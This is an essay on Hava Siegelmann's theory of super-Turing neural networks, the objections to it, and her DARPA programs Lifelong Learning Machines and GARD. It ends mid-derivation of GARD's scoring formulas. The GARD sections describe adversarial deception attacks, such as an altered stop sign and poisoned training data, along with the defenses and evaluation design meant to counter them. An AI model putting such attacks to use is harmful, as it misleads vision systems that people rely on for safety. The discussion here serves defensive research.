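# Hava Siegelmann: from super-Turing computation to DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines program

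## Her theory of what neural networks can compute, 1991 to 2016

Hava Siegelmann is an American computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who works on neural networks and their relation to the brain. She became known for theorems about what such networks can compute in principle, and proved many of them with Eduardo Sontag, her doctoral adviser at Rutgers University. From 2016 to 2020 she was a program manager at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA program managers conceive research programs, select the teams and direct their work for a limited term. Her programs included Lifelong Learning Machines and GARD, which dealt with attacks on AI systems, according to her UMass Amherst faculty profile, *Hava Siegelmann*.

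A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training sets the weights, usually by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are correct. Later training the same network on something new tends to overwrite the weights that its earlier skills depended on, and those skills drop sharply. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, motivated much of her DARPA work.

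Her early theory measured neural networks against the Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1930s model of a computer. The machine has a control unit with finitely many states, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed program. It can compute anything an ordinary computer can. It cannot solve some well-defined problems, most notably the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop.

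### A Turing machine inside a fixed network

Siegelmann and Sontag (1991), in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, asked whether a neural network could in principle solve every problem that a digital computer can, and left aside how anyone would train or build it. Their networks are recurrent, meaning that connections may form loops and the state at one moment feeds into the next. All N units update together by the rule

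xᵢ(t+1) = σ( Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + Σⱼ bᵢⱼ uⱼ(t) + cᵢ )

The x's are the values of the units, the u's are inputs from outside, and a, b and c are the weights. The function σ returns 0 for anything below 0, 1 for anything above 1, and leaves values in between unchanged.

The difficulty is that the number of units, N, never grows. Researchers had known since the 1940s how to build logic gates from on/off units, but a fixed number of on/off units has only finitely many states and cannot simulate an unlimited tape. Jordan Pollack had solved this problem with units that multiply signals together, and people in the field expected multiplication to be necessary. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that weighted sums are enough, provided the units take fractional values and the network stores its memory in the digits of those fractions.

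The cleaner version of the construction came a year later, from Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*. They first replace the tape with two stacks, one for the symbols to the left of the reading head and one for those to the right, so that moving the head means taking a symbol off one stack and putting one on the other. A stack holding the bits a₁, a₂, …, aₖ, top first, then becomes a single number:

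q = Σᵢ (2aᵢ + 1) / 4ⁱ

In base 4, a stored 0 appears as the digit 1 and a stored 1 as the digit 3. An empty stack is the number 0, and the stack 1, 0 is 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. To read the top bit, the network computes σ(4q − 2) = σ(5/4) = 1. To pop a 1, it computes 4q − 3, which gives 13/4 − 3 = 1/4, the code for a stack holding a single 0. To push the 1 back, it divides by 4 and adds 3/4, which gives 1/16 + 3/4 = 13/16. To test whether a stack is empty, it computes σ(4q), which is 0 for the empty stack and 1 for any other.

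Base 4 matters because it leaves a gap between the values of stacks with 0 on top and those with 1 on top. The first group has values from 1/4 up to but not including 1/2, and the second has values of at least 3/4. The network therefore never has to use the sloping part of σ to separate two nearly equal numbers. In plain binary the two ranges would touch, and the network could not tell them apart with one fixed weighted sum.

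The network must also be able to either pop the stack or leave it alone, depending on a control signal c. Instead of multiplying by c, Siegelmann and Sontag use the sum σ(4q − 2a₁ + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c), where a₁ is the top bit. If c is 1, the second term is zero and the first is the popped stack; if c is 0, the first term is zero and the second is q, unchanged. Large negative values inside σ act as inhibitors, setting the unwanted term to zero.

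The simulation is fast. If a Turing machine needs T steps, the network needs about 4T, plus a time proportional to the length of the input. In 1992, 1,058 units were enough to simulate a universal machine, which can run any program. Siegelmann and Sontag later reduced the count to 886, and other researchers reduced it to 25. The simulation also implies that no algorithm can decide whether a given unit will ever take the value 0, or whether a network will ever settle into equilibrium, since an algorithm for either would also solve the halting problem.

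This result is solid but limited in two ways. The weights were constructed by hand, so the theorem gives no reason to think that training would find them. The theorem also requires exact arithmetic. A stack of k symbols takes 2k binary digits, and a network whose values have a fixed number of digits has only finitely many states. Siegelmann returned to bounded precision in work published in 2021.

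### Real weights and an endless table of advice

The networks described so far have rational weights, meaning ratios of two integers. In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) kept the same network but allowed any real numbers as weights, including those whose infinite digits follow no rule. They showed that the network can then compute more than a Turing machine can. In polynomial time, meaning a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the input length, such networks decide exactly the problems in the class P/poly.

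Siegelmann (2003), in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing*, explains the class P/poly by imagining an all-knowing adviser who helps an ordinary Turing machine. If the adviser could give a separate bit for each input, that bit could be the answer, and the machine could decide every problem. The adviser must therefore give the same advice for all inputs of the same length n. There are 2ⁿ binary inputs of that length, so one shared bit is not enough to answer them all. P/poly is the set of problems the machine can decide in polynomial time when the length of the shared advice is bounded by a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ bits.

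A single real weight can hold all of this advice, for every input length. Siegelmann and Sontag work with logic circuits, one for each input length, which are equivalent to advice. They write the circuits' descriptions one after another as the digits of a single number in base 9, using 8 to mark the start of each circuit and 0, 2, 4 and 6 for its contents. Odd digits never occur, which leaves gaps that serve the same purpose as those in the stack code. Given an input of length n, a small network of 16 units strips digits off the number and counts the 8s until it reaches the nth circuit. A second network then runs that circuit on the input. Every weight in the combined network is rational except the one that encodes the circuits.

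A network can solve an uncomputable problem by storing the answers in the digits of a single weight. Suppose all pairs of a program and an input are numbered, and the nth digit of the weight records whether the nth program halts on its input. Given a string of n ones, the network looks up digit n and outputs it, which no Turing machine can do for every n. With exponential time, a network can use a table with an entry for each of the 2ⁿ inputs of length n, so it can decide any problem, though Siegelmann and Sontag point out that most problems also require exponential time.

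Some computable problems lie outside P/poly. If it contained the NP-complete problems, a large family of search and scheduling problems whose solutions are easy to check, much of the standard hierarchy of complexity classes would collapse, which few theorists expect. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that allowing multiplication between units, or replacing σ with any of a wide range of other activation functions, adds nothing beyond a polynomial gain in speed. From this they proposed, on the model of the Church–Turing thesis, that no reasonable analog computer will be more powerful than their networks, up to polynomial time. Their thesis is a conjecture about what people would accept as "reasonable", and it excludes, for instance, machines that can test whether two real numbers are exactly equal.

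If the extra power comes from the digits of the weights, it should depend on how much information those digits hold. In *Computational Power of Neural Networks*, Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann (1997) made this idea precise using a form of Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. They asked how many bits a universal machine needs to produce the first n digits of a weight, and how long it takes.

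| Weights | What the network decides in polynomial time |
|---|---|
| Integers | Regular languages, the problems that need only a finite memory |
| Rationals | P, the same as a Turing machine in polynomial time |
| Reals whose first n digits a machine can rebuild quickly from about log n bits | P/log, where the advice has logarithmic length |
| Computable reals, however slowly their digits come | The computable part of P/poly |
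| Any reals | P/poly |

They found an infinite hierarchy of classes, each strictly larger than the one below, between networks with rational weights and those with unrestricted real weights. The case of computable real weights mattered most in the later dispute. A network whose weights a program can generate cannot decide an uncomputable problem, but it may still be faster than a Turing machine because its running time excludes the time spent computing the weights' digits.

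### Coins and changing weights

Siegelmann looked for the same power in networks without infinitely precise weights, and one source she studied was randomness. Suppose a network has rational weights and a coin that comes up heads with probability p, where p is a real number. Its units have access only to the heads and tails, not to p. In polynomial time, this network can still compute strictly more than a Turing machine can. Its power corresponds to a class called BPP/log, which lies between P and P/poly. The network can estimate p from repeated tosses and so recover some of its digits, but for an input of length n, polynomially many tosses yield only about log n reliable digits. Adding the coin to a network that already has real weights gives it no extra power.

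Changing a network's weights over time can also give it super-Turing power. In *The Super-Turing Computational Power of Plastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, Cabessa and Siegelmann (2014) studied networks whose weights may differ from one time step to the next, as a rough model of plasticity in the brain. Rational weights that switch between just two values, such as 0 and 1, are enough to reach P/poly. More elaborate updates or real weights add no further power. They conclude that plasticity, a more biological idea, can replace the assumption of infinite precision.

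That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because they put no constraint on how the weights change. They attribute the extra power to "potential non-recursive patterns of plasticity", meaning switching schedules that no program could produce. The successive values of a connection that switches between 0 and 1 form a string of bits. If that string is uncomputable, it delivers the same table of advice as the real-valued weight did, one entry at a time. If a program can generate the schedule, an ordinary computer can run that program alongside the network and reproduce everything the network does. The theorem therefore shows that the table can be supplied over time as well as stored in a single number, but not that learning itself lets a machine compute more than a Turing machine can.

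### The objections of Davis and of Maass and Orponen

The logician Martin Davis thought the whole line of work rested on a triviality. In *Precision and Turing-computability*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Davis (2002) called Siegelmann's work "quite misleading". He wrote that her networks in effect provide computable functions of their real weights. A real number can encode any set of natural numbers, so it is hardly surprising that arbitrary real weights yield arbitrary languages, with any uncomputable output resulting from uncomputable weights.

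Davis's point is mathematically right, and the 1997 theorem on computable weights, published five years before his post, establishes much the same thing. It makes statements like the one on her laboratory's page, UMass' *Super-Turing Computation*, that the model "can solve the Halting problem" somewhat less impressive, because the model needs a weight that already contains the answers. His point doesn't undermine the theorems about which problems become decidable in polynomial time and how the model's power rises with the information in the weights. The P/poly result, for example, could not have been predicted from "garbage in, garbage out".

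The continuing disagreement is about physics. From 1994, Siegelmann answered the objection that nobody can build an infinitely precise component by arguing that the real-number weights describe nature. A spring has a stiffness and a planet has a mass, and in her view the system evolves according to the true values whether or not anyone can measure them. In 2003 she gave the example of planets that revolve according to the exact values of the gravitational constant, π and their masses.

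This answers the complaint that an engineer would have to know the weight, but it leaves open whether any physical quantity has infinitely many meaningful digits and, if so, whether they are uncomputable. The digits of π, for example, are computable, since a short program can print them. Even an uncomputable constant would be of little use unless its digits happened to encode a problem that somebody wanted solved. Siegelmann also grants that, over any finite time, rational numbers could replace the constants without changing the qualitative behavior, so the difference appears only in the infinite long run. An observer also could not confirm that a device had super-Turing power, because any finite record of outputs agrees with some computable rule. Davis raised this difficulty in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*.

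Her most technical reply is a lemma from the 1994 paper that she sums up as "linear precision suffices". A computation of T steps depends only on about the first cT bits of the weights and of the units' values, for some constant c. In the proof, each step multiplies an existing rounding error by at most a constant K, which depends on the number of units and the size of the weights, so an initial error e grows to at most about Kᵀe. To keep the final error under 1/4, which is enough to tell a 0 from a 1 at the output, e must be about K⁻ᵀ, which takes a number of bits proportional to T.

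So no single run needs infinite precision, and Siegelmann can fairly say that critics who assume otherwise have misread the model. She calls this a weak form of robustness, and it is weak, because even at one bit per step, a run of a thousand steps depends on differences of about one part in 10³⁰¹. She compares this sensitivity to that of chaotic systems, where the smallest disturbance eventually dominates. The lemma also does not resolve Davis's question, because the first T bits still have to come from somewhere, and for the uncomputable problems no program supplies them for every T.

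The model fares worst under noise. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen added random noise to the values of the units at every step and required only that the network answer correctly with a probability some fixed margin above one half. Under a mild smoothness condition on the noise, which they report holds in every concrete case they examined, the network can recognize only regular languages, as can a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed, finite memory. This holds however small the noise, even with unlimited time and arbitrary real weights. Common kinds of noise limit the network further. Maass and Sontag, the latter a co-author of Siegelmann's, showed that under Gaussian noise a network cannot even recognize whether a string of bits began with a 0.

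These theorems rule out both super-Turing computation and the rational network that simulates a Turing machine, because both rely on storing unlimited memory in the digits of a few values. This limit is not unique to Siegelmann's networks, since any physical computer of fixed size, including a laptop, is strictly speaking a finite automaton. But a digital machine can correct small errors as it runs, and its owner can add memory when it runs out. A fixed analog network can store more only by using ever finer digits, which noise corrupts.

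Siegelmann accepts the mathematics. In 2003 she wrote that continuous noise may reduce the networks to regular languages or to "definite" ones, where only the last few symbols of the input count, and Cabessa and Siegelmann proved that the same happens to plastic networks. She replies that the effect depends on the kind of randomness, since a binary coin preserves or even increases the networks' computational power. She is right, but the noise in springs, transistors and neurons is continuous. The closing remarks of the 1994 paper include the concession that the work may be "not at all relevant" to cognition, because researchers often take neurons to be low-precision devices.

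### From precision to learning

One argument in the 2003 paper anticipates her later work. Step q of a computation needs only about the first q bits of the weights, so the weights need not be complete when the computation begins. A machine could learn the next bits while it computes, and Siegelmann concluded that interleaving learning and computing in this way gives it super-Turing power. This answers the objection that somebody must install an infinitely long number in advance. Whether the machine can compute more than a Turing machine depends on what it learns from. If a program could generate the stream of experience and the learning rule is an algorithm, a Turing machine can simulate both. If the world supplies something uncomputable, the extra power comes from that input, and an ordinary computer connected to the same source would gain it too.

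Her 2013 paper on Turing and adaptivity is part of this shift from infinitely precise weights to machines that adapt. A year later, Cabessa and Siegelmann quoted Turing's 1952 remark that a machine "spoon-fed with particular problems" could not learn in the varying way people do, and offered their results as a possible step in the direction he suggested. By 2018, as a DARPA program manager, Siegelmann was using "super-Turing" to describe machines that change their own program.

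## The Lifelong Learning Machines program and her case for it, 2016 to 2020

Siegelmann joined DARPA in July 2016. She based her case for the program on the argument that AI systems stop learning once engineers have trained them on prepared data and put them into use. She told Federal News Network in 2020 that such a system is "frozen". When people say that AI gets better with experience, she added, the experience is that of whoever prepared the data.

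Siegelmann set out the consequences in *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)*, her July 2018 slides for a DARPA electronics summit. A deployed system malfunctions in circumstances its makers did not prepare it for, and they cannot prepare it for everything. It has no easy way to learn from its errors, and the problem gets worse as more machines operate on their own. The usual remedy is to withdraw the system and retrain it, which she called "just not scalable" in DARPA's 2017 announcement of her program, *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience*. FedScoop reported in *DARPA wants to teach machines to handle new situations like ‘biological systems’* that the agency's call for proposals described retraining as expensive, slow and potentially disruptive to a mission.

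Retraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting, as Siegelmann told a panel in May 2017 (Defense One, *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence That Doesn't Forget Everything It Knows*, 2017). In *Learning over a lifetime* (Savage, 2022), she described a network that has seen a billion examples of driving. If its makers then teach it 200 examples related to an accident, "it may know these 200 cases and forget the billion".

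Her usual example of the alternative was a car that gets better at driving on snowy roads each time it does so. In her slides, she drew the contrast as two graphs of performance against time. The curve for current AI rises during training and flattens once the system is fielded, while the curve for a lifelong learner keeps rising and recovers after a surprise.

The diagnosis was accurate for most neural networks of the time, including those in self-driving cars, but not for all machine learning. Spam filters, for example, had long updated themselves when users marked messages as junk.

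### Does changing its program make a machine super-Turing?

Siegelmann tied this engineering problem to her earlier theory. In the 2017 announcement she said that computers run prewritten programs that cannot adapt as they execute, that this had not changed since Turing's work in the 1930s, and that L2M "calls for a new computing paradigm". In the slides she argued that Turing machines change their output based on the input, while super-Turing machines change their program. She added that nature combines the two, with living things following fixed programs most of the time, altering them when they need to, and storing the altered versions as components for later use.

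She also listed four properties of a Turing machine: it uses discrete values, it is deterministic, its program is written in advance, and it runs one algorithm. According to the slide, changing any of them leads to super-Turing computation. Lifelong learning is listed as a change to the third property, and the other changes are real-valued quantities, randomness and a series of different machines.

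A learning machine can be written as two functions:

yₜ = f(wₜ, xₜ)

wₜ₊₁ = g(wₜ, xₜ)

Here x is the input, y the output and w the weights at step t. The function f produces the machine's behavior, and g is its learning rule. In a frozen system, g returns the old weights. Suppose a program can compute both f and g, as it can for any learning method that people run on a computer. A Turing machine can then write w on its tape, apply f to get the output, apply g to get the new weights, and repeat. Its own instructions never change, because the weights are data on the tape. A universal Turing machine can likewise simulate a machine that rewrites its whole program, because it stores that program on its tape and can overwrite it like any other data.

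Siegelmann quoted Turing in the slides as wanting "a machine that can learn from experience". Turing (1950) had raised this puzzle himself, asking how a machine's rules can change if they are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that the full rules stay fixed, and that the rules that change in learning are "of a rather less pretentious kind". He suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel.

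Siegelmann's own early work also implies that frozen weights do not by themselves prevent a machine from learning. She and Sontag had proved that a network with fixed rational weights can simulate any Turing machine, so such a network can run any learning algorithm, keeping what it learns in the changing values of its units. Nobody would build a practical learner this way, however.

The other three changes on her list fail in a similar way unless they bring in something uncomputable. The 1997 theorem on computable weights already established this for real-valued weights. A Turing machine can replace a fair coin by working through every possible sequence of tosses, though this may take far longer. If a program chooses which machine in a series runs next, the series amounts to one program. A formula on the same slide nearly shows this, since it ranks the machines by the same measure of information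 that the 1997 theorem uses.

The theorem on plastic networks does not help her argument either, because those networks do not learn. Broersma, Stepney and Wendin pointed out in *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) that the changing weights come from outside as a ready-made sequence and do not depend on feedback from an environment. In *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), Cabessa and Strozecki proved that the power of these networks rises with the complexity of that sequence. They also note that outside advice of bounded length adds no power, because a programmer could write it into the machine's program. A car collects only a finite amount of experience in its lifetime, so what it learns on the road adds no power either.

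When the weights do follow a definite learning rule, the network has the same computing power as an ordinary computer. In *Turing complete neural computation based on synaptic plasticity*, Cabessa (2019) studied networks with rational weights in which the strength of a connection changes with the relative timing of the signals on either side of it. He proved that these networks can simulate any Turing machine by storing the machine's state in the connections. They can't compute anything a Turing machine can't, because a program can also carry out the timing rule.

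The L2M teams adopted the super-Turing vocabulary anyway. HRL Laboratories, a research company owned by Boeing and General Motors, named its project the Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning Architecture, or STELLAR. In HRL Laboratories' *STELLAR System Will Enable Autonomous Systems to Learn for Life* (2018), lead investigator Praveen Pilly predicted "Super-Turing capability" from a network that adapts its own program. Pilly's *Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture (STELLAR)* (2022) reports that the team demonstrated the finished system in a driving simulator with changing weather, vehicles and tasks. The system was software running on digital computers, so a Turing machine could compute everything it did.

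The design idea is still good. A machine could run a settled program as long as that program works, change it when conditions change, and keep the revised version for reuse. Engineers can then ask how quickly the machine adapts, how much data it needs and how much old skill it loses. The answers matter a great deal for a car on ice, and none of them depends on computability theory. The word "super-Turing" mainly suggests, wrongly, that Siegelmann's theorems from the 1990s support the program.

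### Five capabilities

Siegelmann's slides list five things an L2M system should be able to do. The first is continual learning, which means learning during execution from data in whatever order they arrive. Standard training assumes that every example is an independent draw from one unchanging source, and engineers shuffle their data to make this roughly true. But a car on the road gets its data in sequence, such as months of dry road followed by a week of snow.

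The system should also adapt to new tasks, using earlier skills in new situations without losing them. Siegelmann used "goal-driven perception" to mean that the system selects its input signals according to its mission, so it may attend to different things in the same scene when its mission changes. HRL tried this with pairs of noisy handwritten digits and with an indoor robot.

Selective plasticity is her name for knowing when to learn. A network has to change some of its weights to learn, but if it freely changes all of them with every new example, it will forget what it learned before. Most of the work on catastrophic forgetting concerns how to choose what to protect while leaving room for new material. The last item, safety and monitoring, is "ensuring correct behavior in a system that continues to change".

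### Safety: learning as the remedy and as the hazard

Siegelmann often presented continued learning during use as the way to make AI safe. She told Federal News Network that L2M was meant to solve the safety issue with current AI. In DARPA's *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019), she predicted that L2M technologies would make self-driving cars "safer than human-driven cars". She reasoned that a car that keeps learning will rarely face a situation it is unprepared for, because its earlier experience will have led it there gradually.

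DARPA also wanted the systems to improve "within a predetermined set of limits that the system cannot override", according to its 2017 announcement. The agency asked the teams for ways to monitor a system's behavior, limit how far it could adapt, and intervene when necessary.

Such requirements make sense because tests before fielding give evidence only about the weights tested, and a car that keeps learning runs on different weights after its first update. A thousand cars with different driving histories would each need separate certification. A frozen system at least keeps the weights that its makers tested. Turing had already observed that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

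If the car in Siegelmann's example learned the 200 accident cases on the road but forgot the billion it had already learned, trying to prevent one kind of accident would leave it unable to drive. Until the forgetting problem is solved, a system that learns while in use can develop failures that its frozen version did not have.

Savage's article gives a small example of the tradeoff. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago, was testing a self-driving car when it stopped at an empty junction and would not move because it had registered a pebble as an unknown object. Liu suggested that a learning car could ask its passenger whether it was safe to continue and use the answer the next time. That would solve the pebble problem, but the stopped car had failed safely, while a learning car whose passenger gave a wrong answer might repeat the mistake at every similar obstacle.

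Learning from experience also helps more with the second encounter than with the first. A car can get better at driving in snow because it will encounter snow again, but it may have a tire blow-out only once and must then rely on what it learned from other situations. A safe response to this sort of surprise, which HRL promised, requires good generalization as well as continued learning.

HRL's response to the demand for limits included a "reflex" module that monitors the main controller and takes over when it predicts trouble. In early tests on Atari games, trouble meant losing a life, and Pilly shows cases where the detector missed it and others where it raised a false alarm. Engineers can enforce a speed limit with a simple device outside the network, but a limit such as "do not endanger pedestrians" requires a component that can recognize the pedestrian and judge the danger, and that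 component will usually be a trained system that also makes errors.

The Federal News Network interviewer asked whether the program had dealt with the safety of autonomous weapons and whether their decisions could be audited. Siegelmann said yes, then described GARD, which concerned deception attacks. She did not explain how anyone would audit a machine that had changed since its last inspection. She was right that a frozen system is unsafe in a changing world, but it doesn't follow that a learning system is safer. The requirement for limits and monitoring suggests that DARPA knew this.

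### The teams and their biological ideas

DARPA announced L2M in March 2017 as a four-year program and issued its call for proposals in April. It excluded research that would bring only incremental improvements. Teams in the first technical area were to build lifelong learning systems and their components, and could demonstrate them in software or a physical machine. Teams in the second were to study how living things learn and turn their findings into algorithms.

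By March 2019 the program supported 30 groups through grants and contracts of different sizes. One award, listed in SAM Daily's *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)* (2018), gave the research institute SRI International about $1.07 million for the first phase, with an option of about $1.10 million for the second. Under a contract that ran from June 2018 to May 2022, HRL's team developed nine components in the first phase and combined them into one system in the second.

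Siegelmann had a long-standing interest in biology and thought evolution had probably already solved much of the problem. "There are almost certainly some secrets there that can be applied to machines," she said in the 2017 announcement. Besides work on the human brain, the call for proposals invited work on the brains of simpler animals and on organisms with no brain, which are less complex but still behave in remarkable ways.

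DARPA's *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018) named several of the teams in May 2018:

- The University of California, Irvine worked on the division of labor between the hippocampus, which records new experience quickly, and the cortex, which learns slowly. A machine with both kinds of memory could compare new inputs with old memories and take in new facts without immediately disturbing established skills.
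- Tufts University studied regeneration in animals such as salamanders. The aim was a flexible robot that could alter its structure and function to recover from injury or suit a new environment.
- The University of Wyoming drew on the way that brains revise memories after recalling them. Its system would use context to pick out the relevant memory modules and recombine them with new sensory input. In her slides Siegelmann linked this to neuromodulation, in which chemical signals change how groups of neurons respond and learn.
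- Columbia University built a neural network that learns to output its own weights, on the model of a "quine", a computer program that prints its own code. This is hard because every training step changes the weights that the network is trying to reproduce.

These projects varied widely in how directly they addressed the problem. The Irvine idea bears directly on catastrophic forgetting, and HRL had a related plan in which a parked car would "sleep", replaying the day's driving and merging it with what it had already learned. The Tufts work treats adaptation as a matter of the body as much as the brain. Columbia's network was more of a puzzle in self-reference. The team was led by Hod Lipson, who had earlier built robots that model their own bodies, and it hoped that a system could use knowledge of its own structure to adapt. But copying its own weights does not itself help a machine learn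 a second task.

The University of Southern California contributed a robotic limb driven by tendons, like an animal's. It made random movements for five minutes, learned from them how its body worked, and then taught itself a walking task. It could also recover when knocked off balance. The limb learned by doing, as Siegelmann wanted, but the walking task alone could not show whether it would keep old skills while acquiring new ones.

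Siegelmann insisted that the teams collaborate, which UMass Amherst described as a change from the usual atmosphere at DARPA. She believed such a large advance was possible only if top researchers combined their strengths and learned from each other. USC Viterbi's *Towards Acing the Turing Test* (2022) describes one example of collaboration, a joint paper by L2M researchers at many institutions on how living things learn throughout their lives.

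### Hardware that supports change

L2M began in DARPA's microelectronics office, and the agency told FedScoop that it wanted new circuits that could support learning on the fly. But the program was mainly about software, as Siegelmann said in 2020. She explained that existing AI chips are good at multiplying matrices very fast, while lifelong learning would need hardware that supports changes. She said she had been discussing this with companies since the program began. In her slides, she adds that the hardware should protect the system against manipulation, which is sensible because the system's weights can keep changing.

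*Super-Turing synaptic resistor circuits for intelligent morphing wing* (Deo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a later example of what such hardware could offer. It cites Siegelmann's theory and uses "super-Turing" for a circuit that learns and computes at the same time. Each component of the circuit conducts current according to a stored weight, which electrical pulses adjust during operation. Starting from random weights, four of these components controlled the shape of a wing in a wind tunnel and learned to reduce drag relative to lift. They also brought the wing out of a stall, where the airflow is chaotic. For comparison, a small neural network on a desktop computer controlled the wing for 30 seconds at a time and trained for about 600 seconds between trials. It learned in calm conditions after 40 rounds but never brought the wing out of the stall.

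The circuit used about 28 billionths of a watt by the researchers' estimate, compared with 5 watts for the computer, but the circuit's figure leaves out the electronics that connected it to the wing. The computer also used a different learning method and learned offline, so the hardware was not the only difference. The circuit's learning rule is a short formula that a computer could simulate, so the gain is in speed and energy. That is a good reason to build such chips, but it doesn't involve computing anything a Turing machine can't.

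### "Something never done before"

In 2020, Siegelmann told UMass Amherst that L2M had "demonstrated actual learning – something never done before". Taken literally, this is wrong, because Turing reported in 1950 that he had taught a simple machine a few things through rewards and punishments, though he did not consider the experiment a real success.

Research on lifelong learning also predated L2M. Thrun and Mitchell published "Lifelong robot learning" in 1995 (cited in *Lifelong Machine Learning with Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*). The papers from AAAI's 2013 symposium, *Lifelong Machine Learning*, dealt with choosing tasks, transferring skills between them and consolidating what a system had learned. Chen and Liu published a book, *Lifelong Machine Learning* (2016), four months before DARPA announced L2M. They defined lifelong learning as learning continuously, accumulating knowledge from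 earlier tasks and using it to help with later ones, which is close to what DARPA then asked for.

A narrower version of her claim, that L2M was a large and ambitious effort in an existing field, is easier to defend. The program brought biologists and computer scientists together on an unusual scale for this problem, and its goal was to build systems that combined capabilities people had mostly studied separately. Siegelmann was more cautious elsewhere in the same interview, saying that it is very hard for a machine to learn actively and that "there is still much to be done".

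## GARD and her other DARPA programs, 2019 onward

Siegelmann told Federal News Network that she spent roughly her first two years at DARPA in its hardware office, where she began L2M, and then moved to the Information Innovation Office. There, in February 2019, she started a second large program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). L2M dealt with machines that fail because the world has changed. GARD dealt with deception attacks, in which an adversary deliberately alters an input or a training example to make a learning system err.

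DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the agency's announcement of the program, gives the usual example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car's vision system reads it as a 45 mph speed limit, though a human driver would not be confused. Siegelmann said that the field had "rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities", and that attack methods still at an early stage would become far more destructive.

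### Defenses that failed against the next attack

Researchers had proposed dozens of defenses by 2019, but most protected against one particular attack and failed against others. DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, dated 12 February 2019, described an arms race in which each new defense led to an attack that got around it. It added that researchers were becoming pessimistic and that some theoretical work suggested attacks on deep neural networks might be inevitable.

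The call described one defense, adversarial training, as more promising. Developers look for the small changes to each training example that most mislead the network, then train it to give the right answer anyway. They aim to make the network withstand every change below a certain size, however an attacker finds it. But the training is slow, and it protects only against changes that are small by the measure the developers chose. For example, a network that withstands faint changes across a whole picture may still fail when someone puts a bright sticker in one corner.

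Siegelmann wanted defenses that would hold against many kinds of attack, and she took the immune system as her model. It "identifies attacks, wins and remembers the attack", she said, and so responds better the next time. The analogy supports adaptive defenses, but immune memory works best against something the body has already met, and influenza viruses change often enough to escape it.

If a defense learns from attacks, attackers can influence what it learns. The same is true of any L2M system, because its training data comes from surroundings that an adversary may control. In its announcement, DARPA said GARD would eventually address a range of systems, including those that adapt during their lifetime.

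In the call, DARPA wrote that methods inspired by living things might be invaluable, but that "biological fidelity is not by itself evidence for adversarial robustness". It would judge every method by how well it defended AI systems. Understanding biology was not one of the program's goals, although it had been one of L2M's.

### The design of the program

GARD was to last 48 months. The first phase, of 12 months, would deal with a single sensor, such as one camera or one microphone. The second and third, of 18 months each, would move on to several sensors of the same kind, then to combinations such as sound with video. Attacks would also become harder, and by the third phase the defenses would face attackers who knew everything about the system, including its weights.

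Some teams would work on theory, studying what makes a learning system vulnerable and how much protection a given amount of computing can provide. Others would build defenses. A separate team would build the testbed, and DARPA barred any organization chosen for theory or defenses from this role so that no team would set the tests for its own work. A government evaluator would then design and run the main tests. This separation was probably the best feature of the design, because researchers who test their own defenses have little reason to keep looking for an attack that breaks them.

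The tests were to cover both corrupted training data and altered inputs. They would use physical objects as well as digital files, with at least one physical test in each phase. Every defense team had to work on still images and on either sound or video. The images would come from collections as large as ImageNet, a standard set of more than a million labeled photographs, because much of the earlier work had used data too simple to show whether a defense would work at scale. Text was optional, so the required tests did not include language models, which have since become the most widely used AI systems.

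DARPA excluded protection against ordinary random noise, reasoning that an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never arise by chance. It also excluded military systems, military data, and defenses that only detect an attack.

The program's most consequential restriction was that teams could use only published attacks, including any that appeared during its four years. This kept the program from creating more attacks, but a real adversary can study a particular defense and design an attack for it. The testbed team could adapt published attacks to new scenarios, which partly made up for this limitation. The program relied on its theorists to address attacks that nobody had thought of yet.

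### The two scores

DARPA measured a defense with four accuracy figures:

- N is the system's accuracy when nobody attacks it and it has no defense.
- P is its accuracy under attack with no defense.
- B is its accuracy under attack with an existing baseline defense, such as adversarial training.
- M is its accuracy under attack with the new defense.

Two scores follow from these, the Defense Figure of Merit and the Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense:

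DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

DFOM is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense recovers, so 1 is a perfect defense and 0 a useless one. DIBD compares that recovery with the baseline's, and anything above 1 is an improvement. The goals rose steeply from phase to phase:

| | Phase 1: DFOM / DIBD | Phase 2: DFOM / DIBD | Phase 3: DFOM / DIBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 2 | above 0.95 / 3 |
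| Sound and video | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 10 | above 0.95 / 100 |

Suppose an image classifier is right 90 percent of the time. An attack reduces that to 10 percent, the baseline defense raises it to 40, and a new defense raises it to 74. Then DFOM = 64/80 = 0.80 and DIBD = 64/30 = 2.13. The new defense meets both phase 2 goals for images but neither phase 3 goal.

No other defense could pass phase 3 in this example either. A perfect one would restore accuracy to 90 percent, and its DIBD would be 80/30, or about 2.67, which is still below 3. The obstacle is the baseline. Write r for the share of the lost accuracy that the baseline recovers:

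r = (B − P) / (N − P)

DIBD = DFOM / r

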